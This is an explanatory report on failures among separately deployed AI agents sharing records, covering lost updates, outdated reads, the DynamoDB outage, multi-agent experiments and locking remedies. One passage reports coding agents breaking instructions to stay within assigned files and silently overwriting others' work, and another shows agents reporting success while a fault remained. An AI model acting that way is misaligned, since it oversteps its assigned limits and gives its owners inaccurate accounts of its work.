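# Failures from interactions among separately deployed AI agents in one organization

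## Separately owned agents and the systems they share

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or changing a server setting, and carries them out through tools. Large organizations now run many agents, usually with no single group in charge of all of them. For example, a support team deploys one to answer complaints, finance deploys another to chase invoices, and the infrastructure team deploys a third to reduce the cloud bill. The team that writes an agent's instructions and answers for what it does is the agent's owner. But the agents work on the same customer records, cloud account and ticket queues, and an owner often doesn't know which other agents use them.

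Separately owned agents that share systems can cause failures even when each agent does what its owner asked. For example, two agents may each give an unhappy customer a credit that their instructions allow, but the total may break a company rule that neither agent was checking. Engineers have seen similar failures for decades in telephone networks, data centers and stock markets. Now, however, language models make the choices, and almost any department can deploy one.

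### How agents meet in the same records

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs surrounding software to act. That software sends the model its instructions, a task, and a list of tools with the parameters each one takes. If the model replies with a tool's name and parameter values, the software runs the tool (for example, a search of the customer database) and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call. The model can also write to the database by putting the new values in a tool call.

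When an agent looks up a customer's record, it gets a text copy, which doesn't update if another agent changes the record a minute later. The database accepts any valid change from a program with the right credentials, and nothing in the loop alerts the agent's owner that a second agent is editing the same row.

Shared state is data or settings that more than one agent can read or change, and organizations create it on purpose. A company might keep one customer database, for example, so that sales, billing and support all see the same customer records. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) describes workers going further by giving AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases.

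Many agents also come with purchased software. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), based on a late-2025 survey of 1,050 IT leaders, reports that 36% of agents are prebuilt by software vendors, 34% are embedded in larger business platforms, and 30% are built in-house. TechTarget's *Enterprise AI is becoming a coordination problem* points out that a customer-service platform, an office suite and an analytics tool may each include AI that tries to automate the same process, with conflicting results. A vendor can hardly plan for the other agents a buyer is using.

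### Independent agents and designed teams

Much of the research on "multi-agent systems" is about teams of agents that one developer designs as a unit, rather than agents with separate owners. In such a team, a coordinating agent splits a job into parts, hands the parts to specialist agents and assembles the results. The specialists may well misunderstand one another, but the developer wrote all the instructions, has one log of the messages and can change any part when something goes wrong.

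Separately owned agents have instructions written at different times for different purposes, perhaps for different models, and their owners keep separate logs. The owner of a marketing agent can rewrite its instructions without telling anybody in billing. The coordinating software is also split. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once, partly because companies don't trust any single vendor with security and permissions. A coordinator on one platform may have no information about agents on the other two. Salesforce says half of all agents are in "isolated silos", meaning outside any multi-agent system, but such an agent can still write to a database that twenty others use.

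*Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be 'Very Ugly'* (Alspach, 2026) reports a hypothetical example from James Robinson, the chief information security officer of the security company Netskope. Every analyst on a security team has several agents running, and an employee reports a suspicious email. Six agents take up the incident at the same moment, and all six contact the same person to help. Robinson expects that to be "really, really messy and confusing". The confusion arises even though no agent is faulty and each has a good reason to respond. They lack a way to detect that another agent has already claimed the case. Robinson compares the remedy to early Ethernet, where computers on a shared cable had to detect when two of them were transmitting at once.

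Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture was less worried, telling Alspach that two human analysts sometimes pick up the same case too, and that the system that already manages their work can decide who takes it. That should work if all six agents get their cases from that system, but agents that different teams have attached to the mail server, the laptops and the login service may not get them there.

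*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly. In conflict, agents with different goals work against each other. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms somebody else, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high together. Robinson's six responders are a case of miscoordination, which is probably the most common kind of failure inside one organization, since the owners at least nominally want the same thing. But teams' targets can differ. If one agent has instructions to cut cloud costs and another has instructions to keep spare servers running, they are in conflict even though one company pays for both.

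### How many agents organizations run, and how many they track

Published counts of agents per organization vary widely. Salesforce reports an average of 12 among organizations with at least 1,000 employees, and the software vendor Jitterbit (2026) reports 28. The 2,000 technology executives in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) expected to deploy an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. They put that at 38% more than they had at the time, which implies about 1,200 in early 2026. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* reports more than 500,000 agents in Microsoft's own corporate environment.

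Salesforce and IBM define agents similarly, so definitions don't explain the hundredfold gap. Salesforce counts AI that makes decisions and carries out tasks on its own, and IBM counts systems that can initiate, coordinate or execute multi-step actions with limited human intervention. IBM's respondents work for large organizations, with about 33,500 employees on average, but the gap probably also reflects what people count as one agent. Some may count only projects that the IT department runs, while others may include every assistant that an employee has put together in an afternoon. One agent can also mean many running programs. Cowork, an agent that Microsoft uses internally, had 58,000 active users, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). None of these totals measures how many agents can write to the same records,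 which would be the useful number for collisions.

Adoption is also uneven. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But across all 1,719 responses, which McKinsey collected in May and June 2026, the share scaling agents in any one department was at most 12%, the figure for IT, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. At many companies, then, agents from different departments have had few chances to interfere with one another.

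Forecasts of agent numbers are often quoted without being labeled as forecasts. The most quoted one, 150,000 agents at the average Fortune 500 company by 2028, comes from an April 28 press release by Gartner (2026). Gartner put the 2025 figure at fewer than 15, which is consistent with Salesforce's count but not IBM's. It published no method with the forecast. The 67% growth in Salesforce's title is also a projection, from 12 agents to about 20 within two years.

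The survey results are more consistent on tracking, which is generally poor. IBM's explainer on agent sprawl cites a figure from its own research institute that only 18% of organizations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the company Strata commissioned, found that 21% had a real-time registry and another 32% had records that lag behind. Another survey, of 418 IT and security professionals, found that 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, half of them more than once, while 68% reported high confidence in their visibility (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

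Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for that last survey and helped write the questions, so the results warrant some suspicion. Finding an unknown agent can also be a sign that an organization is looking for them. Still, the general direction of the results is plausible. Seventy percent of the executives in the IBM Institute for Business Value study said that teams deploy technology faster than IT can track it, and even Microsoft uses its registry to find duplicate agents and agents without an owner.

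None of this evidence counts failures between agents. The closest figure comes from IBM (2026), which reports an average of 54 agent incidents per organization in a year, where an incident is any unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct. IBM reports that 17% of incidents took more than four hours to contain, and that a third of those caused cascading system failures. But one agent can start a cascade through ordinary software, and IBM's figures don't separate those cases from cases involving several agents.

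### What counts as an interaction failure

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, LMU Munich and the University of Notre Dame, gives a fairly strict test for separating the two. It starts with an organization-wide constraint, a rule that must hold across all the agents together. Each run of the workflow produces a trace τ, which contains the messages, tool calls, results and record updates. The context K contains the policies, permissions and facts that applied. The constraint is then a function φ(τ, K), which equals 1 if the rule held at the relevant point and 0 if it did not. If there is too little evidence to decide, the run stays unassessed.

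A violation (φ = 0) is an interaction failure only if it passes four criteria:

1. There is an identifiable boundary where roles or workflow states meet, such as a handoff, a delegation, a review or a shared action.
2. That boundary contributed to the violation, by introducing, amplifying, authorizing or preserving it.
3. The violation is material: the rule no longer holds at the endpoint that matters.
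4. Specific steps in the trace link the boundary to the effect.

One of the study's simulations caps compensation at $40 per customer per quarter. Suppose the support agent pays a customer $25 and the retention agent pays the same customer another $25 a week later, each within its own limit. The boundary between the agents is the shared series of payments, and it contributed to the failure because neither payment breaks the cap alone. The evidence is the two ledger entries, which total $50. If the support agent had paid all $50 itself, it would have broken the same cap without any interaction failure. The customer is satisfied in both cases, so a test that only checks whether the agents finished their job would pass both. This is why Ma and colleagues record task completion separately.

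The fourth criterion is hard to meet outside a laboratory. When two owners keep separate logs, or one keeps none, there may be no way to prove that a failure came from the interaction between their agents, even when it did.

For their experiments the researchers built five simulated workflows, each with roles, policies, permissions and a full record of what happened.

| What the agents do | What must stay true | Main runs |
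|---|---|---|
| Compensate one customer over successive contacts | Total payments stay within the shared cap | 60 |
| Review a colleague's explanation of an incident | The verdict follows the evidence, whatever the colleague's power | 480 |
| Pass a discount request through summaries and records | Its approval status stays correct | 150 |
| Ask a specialist agent for restricted information | The requester gets only what they may see | 90 |
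| Route a contract to a reviewer | The reviewer has the policy evidence the job requires | 240 |

The total of 1,158 includes 48 follow-up runs on the effect of a colleague's power and 90 solo reviews for calibration. The agents ran on ten model implementations from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulations needed no planted malicious instructions. A program scored whatever it could read directly from the records, such as payment totals, and a fixed language model judged questions of meaning.

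The main failure occurred with all ten implementations in four of the workflows and with six of them in the incident review. For example, agents broke the shared spending cap in 47 of 60 runs and passed restricted information to an unauthorized requester in 70 of 90. No implementation was safest in every workflow, and their rankings in different workflows correlated only weakly (0.36 on average), so buying a better model looks like an unreliable fix. The individual rankings are also uncertain, because some workflows had as few as six runs per model.

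The researchers designed each workflow to give one particular failure an opportunity to occur, so these percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in companies. The researchers also wrote all the roles themselves, which made the agents more like a designed team than like separately owned agents that share a database. Separately owned agents have less information about one another, which should make failures more likely, but real companies have controls that a simulation leaves out. It is not known which effect is larger.

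### Emergent failures and their precedents

People often call failures like these "emergent", which can make them sound more mysterious than they are. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), uses the word for behavior that is "not easily predictable from the behavior of their components". Such behavior can still have an ordinary explanation afterwards. In *Emergent Misbehavior* (2013), Rushby discussed Mogul's examples, which are mostly performance problems in operating systems and networks, and asked whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected. Rushby answered "probably the latter", but added that it may still be useful to treat them as different in kind when the setting is complicated enough. The $50 payout fits the description "just unexpected", because anyone with both agents' instructions and the company's policy could have predicted it, but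 nobody had all three.

A closer precedent is what telephone engineers called feature interaction, which they encountered in the 1980s and 1990s as phone companies added one optional feature after another. Suppose Ann's line blocks calls to a certain number, and Bob forwards his calls to that same number. When Ann dials Bob, she reaches the number that her line blocks. The blocking feature checked the number she dialed, and the forwarding feature sent the call where Bob wanted it. Debugging either feature on its own finds no fault, because no specification covered whose preference should take priority. Checking combinations in advance quickly becomes a large task, since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and 1,200 form 719,400. Most of those pairs will never act on the same record, but someone has to know which ones do.

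Outages at cloud companies and accidents in algorithmic trading are useful comparisons because they are well documented. Engineers publish postmortems, which are written accounts of an outage, its causes and its repair, and regulators reconstruct market crashes trade by trade. In both fields, programs from different authors act on a shared system faster than people can follow. Language-model agents differ from these programs in several ways. Conventional programs mostly apply fixed rules, so engineers can often replay a failure, whereas an agent may respond differently the second time. It may also ask a person about something odd, or get around an obstacle in a way its owner never considered. An agent takes seconds or minutes over a step, far longer than a trading program, which gives people more time to intervene but also gives its information more time to go out of date. The organizations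 differ too, since trading firms are rivals, while teams in one company answer to the same management, which can impose a common rule on all of them. Outage reports can therefore show that a mechanism exists and how it unfolds, but not how often language-model agents would trigger it.

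## Conflicting writes and outdated reads

The simplest interaction failures come from timing. An agent reads a record, spends a while working out what to do, and then acts. If another agent changes the record in the meantime, the first agent may overwrite that change or act on outdated information.

### How an update gets lost

Suppose a customer has $100 of store credit. A support agent is adding $25 as an apology for a late delivery, and a billing agent is deducting $40 to pay an invoice. Both agents read the balance, calculate a new one and write it back.

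| Time | Support agent | Billing agent | Balance in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads $100 | | $100 |
| 10:00:05 | | Reads $100 | $100 |
| 10:00:20 | | Writes $60 | $60 |
| 10:00:45 | Writes $125 | | $125 |

The balance should be $85, whichever agent goes first. It ends at $125 because the support agent calculated from a balance that was 45 seconds old and overwrote the $40 deduction. This is a lost update, in which an agent silently overwrites a change it has not seen. The database accepted both writes, and both agents' logs show success.

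Database engineers judge such cases by serializability, the property that a concurrent run ends as if the agents had run one after another in some order. Either order gives $85 here, so a result of $125 fails the test, however well each agent reasoned. *CoAgent* (2026), which adapts database methods to language-model agents, similarly describes two agents that reasoned soundly but failed because of how their reads and writes interleaved.

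Two agents' writes can conflict even when they change different details. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two coding agents working on one file, one speeding up a function and the other fixing a bug in a different function. Both start from the same version and save the whole file, so the later save erases the earlier agent's work. The same thing can happen to the notes field on a customer record if two agents each save a full new version of the text.

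In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to one shared item at the same time, with nothing to stop the latest write from replacing the others. Silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

### Outdated reads

An agent can also cause harm without overwriting anything, by relying on a value that another agent has since changed. In an example from Khan, several agents are fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. They share an item that describes the project's database, and version 3 of it names PostgreSQL. One agent reads version 3 to write a migration script, which changes the database's structure, and another reads it to write test data. A third agent then switches the project to a different database, SQLite, and saves version 4. The first two agents finish and save their work in their own files. No error appears, and each file contains what its agent meant to write,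 but the migration script and the test data are for the wrong database.

Outdated reads are harder to find afterwards than lost updates. A lost update leaves two writes to the same record, which an engineer can see if the database keeps the record's history. Finding an outdated read requires knowing which version each agent read before it acted, and many systems log writes but not reads.

Language-model agents can also use outdated information because whatever they read stays in the conversation that the model receives at each step. An agent may look up a record at step 5 and use it again at step 12 without looking it up again. In 8,400 steps of coding work by agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Khan found that only 26% of the agents' references to shared items came with a fresh look-up in the same step. Khan estimates that the remembered information was at most about 81 seconds old, but these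 were short runs with steps of around five seconds. An agent that works for hours could be using much older information.

A correction can also arrive too late. Yang and colleagues describe how one agent sends a plan to its teammates, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it.

### Races that do no damage

Engineers call it a race when the outcome depends on which of two programs happens to act first. Khan gives a formal definition of one kind, the structural race condition. Let H be the history of reads and saves, s a shared item, and v a version number of s. H contains a structural race on s if and only if two agents

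1. both read s at version v,
2. each generate a change to it, δ₁ and δ₂, and
3. both save with v as the version they expect to find, with no new read after the first save.

The store-credit example meets all three conditions, but the Django example doesn't because the two misled agents saved to their own files instead of competing to write the same item. Khan also uses "structural race" for outdated reads across items, which this definition excludes.

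The definition does not require the result to be wrong. If two agents read the same support ticket and both mark it "resolved", that is a structural race, but it does no harm. Khan's earlier drafts included harm in the definition by requiring a final state outside every valid route to the goal. Reviewers objected that this was circular, since there is no agreed way to say which routes are valid when the shared item is ordinary text. Under the revised definition, a program can find races from the log alone, without determining whether they did harm.

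In one of Khan's experiments, four agents designed a data pipeline together. Each wrote one component and read the other three. With version checks switched off, 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on an outdated version of another agent's component. The rate was nearly the same in all eight subject areas, from healthcare to gaming, probably because the experiment always had four agents writing at once. Khan didn't measure whether the outdated reads made the designs worse.

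In another experiment, which did assess quality, four agents again wrote separate items, this time for coding tasks, and a language model judged whether the results fitted together. It rated all 600 runs coherent, 300 with version checks and 300 without. This is some evidence that outdated reads are often harmless when agents have clearly separate jobs. But nobody had compared the model's verdicts with those of human experts, and it may have passed every run because it was lenient.

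In a third experiment, outdated information even seemed to help. All four agents edited a single item, and in half of about 1,000 runs one agent worked from the original version after the fifth step. The judge found a corrupted result in 29% of those runs, compared with 41% of the runs in which every agent stayed up to date. Khan attributes the difference to the up-to-date agents all seeing the same unfinished problem and proposing overlapping fixes, while the outdated agent worked on something else.

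### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A race at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, did far more damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened on October 19 and 20, 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs reach it by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates that name into the network addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS had automated the DNS updates.

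The automation had two parts. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan, which listed the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in separate groups of data centers, so that one could carry on if another failed. The outage began as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked once that it was newer than the plan already in place, and began applying it to DynamoDB's names one at a time. It ran into unusually long delays.
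2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it to every name.
3. The second Enactor then started a cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and applied its old plan there, replacing the newer one. Its check had been right at the start but was now out of date.
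5. The cleanup deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. The name now had no network addresses at all.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Step 4 combines an outdated read (the check) with a lost update (the newer plan). On its own, that would probably have been a minor problem, since the old plan still pointed to machines and the next plan would have replaced it. The cleanup turned it into an outage. Deleting very old plans is sensible only if no Enactor is still applying one. AWS had each Enactor make its changes to a name in a single transaction, which kept two Enactors from leaving a mixture of their plans behind but didn't stop an Enactor from applying an outdated plan.

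DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause within an hour and restored its addresses by 2:25 AM, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, until 2:20 PM. Much of the delay came from EC2, which rents out virtual servers. The software that manages EC2's physical machines holds a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to set up so many leases that they timed out before it finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the managing machines, and by 5:28 AM all the leases were back.

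This created a backlog of the network configurations that new virtual servers need, so some servers started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began using these servers too early. The load balancers' health checks alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing good capacity and putting it back. Engineers turned off part of this automatic response at 9:36 AM. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 PM, but some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, had to wait until the following morning. An overload that outlasts its trigger in this way is a separate mechanism called a metastable failure.

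AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. The Enactors were three copies of one program with one purpose, not language-model agents, and they had no conflicting instructions. The fault stayed hidden because an Enactor normally finishes quickly, so its check at the start is still accurate at the end. Language-model agents routinely have delays that were exceptional for an Enactor.

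### Agents that choose their own tasks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents interfered with one another's work. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data, and a library for drawing graphics. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many had to be done in a fixed order, from 2 to 16. They ran every combination five times.

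In one version of the experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance. In the other, the agents chose their own subtasks and sent messages to coordinate.

| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organizing team was therefore slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and attempted subtasks before the work they depended on was ready. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the number of simultaneous edits "substantial" but give the counts only in a plot. They report that none of these conflicts arose when a program assigned the subtasks. However, under central assignment a slow agent held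 up the others, because a faster one couldn't take over its work. The difference was only about a second, but the wait grew when more subtasks depended on one another.

At the start of each round, every agent in the self-organizing teams received an accurate list of the status and owner of all 20 subtasks. The agents then responded at the same time, so the list was out of date as soon as one of them claimed a subtask. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to round to two. Netskope's hypothetical six security agents, which all contact the same employee about one email, would fail in the same way. Separately owned agents usually have no shared list, so they would probably do worse.

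Some details of the study make its numbers hard to interpret. The appendix describes a lock that refused an edit if another agent was already editing the file, so some of the simultaneous edits may have been refused attempts, although the main text describes them as silent overwrites. Each test run also covered all 20 subtasks, so some of the failed tests probably reflect unfinished work rather than conflicts. But the researchers repeated runs that exceeded the round limit and left out those that still didn't finish. Only self-organizing teams needed repeats, 91 in all, so the comparison may make those teams look better than they were.

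*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had submitted to 2,807 public software projects. It found that 79% of the pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. The researchers then tried to merge one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two changes by OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products.

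The gap may be due more to the projects than to the agents, because overlapping pull requests from different products occurred in only 122 projects, and those may be unusual. In about 27% of the conflicting files, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15% both had created the same new file with different contents. Ogenrwot and Businge's *AgenticFlict* (2026) instead compared each pull request with the current state of its project and, according to Xu and colleagues, found conflicts in 27.67% of cases.

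Git, the version-control software that the projects use, detects overlapping edits and does not merge them automatically, so these conflicts are not lost updates. But Git only compares text. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks. Customer databases often lack even the check for overlapping edits.

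### Why slow agents collide more

A short calculation shows how much an agent's slowness affects the expected number of conflicts per task. Suppose n agents share N records. Each agent starts λ tasks an hour, and each task lasts T hours and involves k records.

Another agent's task overlaps with this one if it starts less than T hours before it or less than T hours after it. That is a window of 2T hours, and the other n − 1 agents start (n − 1)λ tasks an hour between them, so on average 2(n − 1)λT tasks overlap with this one. If two tasks each pick k records at random out of N, they have k²/N records in common on average. Multiplying the two gives

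expected conflicts per task ≈ 2(n − 1)λTk²/N.

If 40 agents each start 6 tasks an hour, and each task lasts 5 minutes and involves 20 of 100,000 records, about 39 other tasks overlap with any given task. Each shares 0.004 records with it on average, so the expected number of conflicts per task is 0.156, and the chance of at least one is about 14% (1 − e^−0.156). The whole organization would have about 19 conflicts an hour. If the tasks lasted 50 milliseconds, as they might for conventional software, conflicts would be 6,000 times less frequent, or about one every two weeks.

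The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Tasks start at random times, independently of one another. If many agents start work at 9 AM or respond to the same event, there will be more conflicts.
- Every record is equally likely to come up. In practice some customers and settings get far more attention than others. If all the work fell on a tenth of the records, the chance of a conflict would rise from 14% to nearly 80%.
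- Each agent reads all its records at the start and writes at the end, so that any overlap matters. An agent that reads each record just before changing it runs less risk.
- Any shared record counts as a conflict. Two agents that only read a record do each other no harm.

The last assumption affects the result most. Suppose each task changes only 2 of its 20 records and just reads the other 18. A lost update requires both tasks to change the same record, and the expected number of such records falls to 0.0016 per task. The expected number of records that one task changes and the other only reads is 0.028, about 18 times as high. If agents read much more than they write, outdated reads should be more common than lost updates, though lost updates are easier to notice.

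Gray, Helland and colleagues (1996), in *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, made a similar calculation for databases that keep a full copy of the data on each of several machines. Like the formula above, their model has equally popular records and a fixed rate of new tasks, and it ignores reads. They start with a single machine, where each task locks records as it reaches them and a conflict forces one task to wait. In the notation used here, the chance that a task has to wait is (n − 1)λTk²/(2N), a quarter of the formula above. One factor of two arises because a running task has, on average, reached only half of its records. The other arises because Gray and colleagues count the tasks running at a given moment, rather than all those that overlap with a task at any point. For the 40 agents, that would be 0.039 expected conflicts per task instead of 0.156.

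Conflicts grow much faster when each machine keeps its own copy of the data. With ten machines instead of one, ten times as many tasks start each second. Each task has to update ten copies, so it takes ten times as long and runs alongside a hundred times as many others. Conflicts therefore rise by a factor of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Gray and colleagues find this cubic growth both for conflicts and for deadlocks, in which programs wait for one another in a circle. The result doesn't carry over directly to agents that share one database, because their tasks don't get longer as more agents join. Their conflicts grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

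In a less famous part of the paper that applies more closely to language-model agents, Gray and colleagues consider laptops that leave the network for a day, work on their own copies of the data and send in their changes at night. The number of conflicts per hour is proportional to the time spent disconnected and to the square of the number of machines. This matches the formula above for a whole organization, with the disconnected time in place of T and n in place of n − 1. An agent that reads some records and then spends five minutes on a task is much like a disconnected laptop, because it works from a private copy while the original changes.

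Gray and colleagues also warn of a "scaleup pitfall", in which a prototype works well on two machines but breaks down when a company expands it. The same could easily happen with agents. With the numbers used above, a pilot with two agents would have a conflict about every 42 hours, rare enough for somebody to fix by hand. Forty agents would have about 780 times as many conflicts.

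## Locks, version checks and repair for slow agents

*CoAgent* documents an outdated read on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts, stops and updates programs. Each program runs from an image, a packaged copy of its code. A faulty update had left three services, including one called geo, with a bad image. One agent had to find every service with the wrong image and restore the right one. Another had to prepare a canary release for geo, which sends a small share of live traffic to a separate test copy called the canary. That agent's instructions were to look up geo's current image and use it for the canary.

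| Time | Repair agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists the services and finds three with the bad image | |
| 4.5 s | | Reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 s | | Creates the canary with the bad image |
| 8.2 s | Restores the right image on its three services | |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. No alarm went off, because the canary would not start running until the next release. The repair agent saw the canary when it listed the services one last time, but decided it wasn't part of the incident. *CoAgent* argues that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems overstated, since a more suspicious agent might have looked into the canary at that point.

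### Why no order gives this result

If the agents had worked one after the other, the canary would have ended up with the good image in either order. If the repair agent goes first, the release agent copies the good image. If the release agent goes first, the repair agent's search finds four bad services instead of three and fixes them all. (This assumes that it would fix a canary it found in its first search, although it ignored the one it found in its last.) The actual result matches neither order, so the run was not serializable.

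With many agents there are too many orders to try, so engineers instead draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first must come earlier in any equivalent order. This happens when the first agent read a value before the second changed it, or wrote a value that the second then read or replaced. If the arrows form no loop, some order fits all of them and the run is serializable. In the canary case, the repair agent listed the services before the release agent added one, so an arrow runs from repair to release. The release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so another arrow runs back, forming a loop.

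A serializable run can still go wrong. For example, the two $25 payments that together exceeded a $40 cap would also exceed it if made one after the other, in either order. *CoAgent* treats such cases as faults in the instructions and guarantees only that agents working at the same time do no worse than agents taking turns.

### Taking turns and dividing up the writes

The simplest remedy is to run one agent at a time. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with running agents in parallel, using pairs of coding requests from developers who didn't know of each other. In the harder pairs, both requests changed the same code in ways that clashed, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants an option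 to sort it in descending order.

Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 16% of these pairs when they worked in parallel. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, they succeeded in 54%, using about the same number of tokens. A single agent given both requests satisfied them in 62%.

Even when agents took turns, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handoffs on the harder pairs. Across all sequential runs, the first request passed its tests in 37% of those with an overwrite and 73% of those without one. Showing the second agent a history of the earlier edits raised the overwrite rate from 15% to 30% of handoffs, apparently because the agent often mistook those edits for failed attempts at its own task.

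Having agents take turns is also impractical in a large organization. Forty agents that each start six five-minute tasks an hour produce 20 hours of work every hour, far too much for a single queue.

A company can instead give each agent its own records to change. This prevents lost updates, but it would not have prevented the canary case. The two agents already changed different things, since one repaired existing services and the other only created a new one, but each relied on something the other was about to change. Dividing up the reads as well would have stopped the release agent from doing the first step of its job, looking up geo's image.

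Even a good division of work may fail if only the agents' instructions enforce it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* that coding agents frequently broke instructions to stay within their assigned files and silently overwrote one another's work. In a small test in *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claimed files by posting chat messages. In one of two runs, both agents posted at the same moment, neither noticed the clash, and the resulting program passed no tests. When software refused conflicting claims, all seven runs succeeded.

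### Separate copies, merged later

Programmers usually let each agent work on its own copy of the code and merge the copies afterwards. This is hardly possible with a running cluster or a live customer database, because there is only one. Separate copies would not have helped with the canary either. Both would have started with the bad image, and the agents would have edited different services, so the merge would have shown no conflict.

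Merging also comes late, after the agents have settled on incompatible designs. Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways to merge the work of parallel agents on the harder pairs. Combining the edits directly succeeded 10% of the time, merging with Git 14%, and having a model resolve the conflicts 16%. In 58% of the failures on these pairs across all the parallel set-ups, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Letting the agents exchange messages raised success to between 20% and 32%. Some agents agreed on a sound design and still failed, for example because each left the merging to the other.

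A database can merge some changes safely and automatically. If the support agent in the store-credit example sends "add $25" instead of a new balance, and the billing agent sends "subtract $40", the database can apply both changes to the $100 balance in either order and reach $85. But most business decisions aren't additions, and a business rule that covers several records needs a separate check.

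Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger test of merging, in which teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured what share of proposed changes the agents merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

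Agents running on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In the 80-agent teams, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed only a small fraction. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because the typical agent worked mostly on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as CEO made little difference.

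A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents have divided up the files, which leaves them exposed to outdated reads. It was also a poor measure of the games' quality. Every model produced bad games, which ran at unplayable speeds and had incomprehensible interfaces.

### Locks

A lock reserves a record for one agent. In the standard version, two-phase locking, a program takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds them all until it finishes. Several programs can hold a shared lock on the same record, but an exclusive lock prevents other programs from locking it at all. The result is always serializable, but an agent that spends ten minutes reasoning may block others for that long.

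Locks fixed the canary but saved no time. The release agent needed to add a service to the list that the repair agent had locked, and the repair agent needed to change geo, which the release agent had locked. The software broke this deadlock by canceling the release agent's work, so the release agent had to start again after the repair agent finished. Running at the same time with locks, the two agents took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when they ran one after the other.

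Shorter locks don't solve the problem, because a lock has to last from the read to the write. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had agents cancel the same retail order or change its address at the same time. When the software locked the order only during each database call, four agents caused three conflicts per run and eight agents caused seven, the same as with no locks. Holding locks for the whole task prevented every conflict, but these locks covered all orders, so agents also had to wait for others working on unrelated orders.

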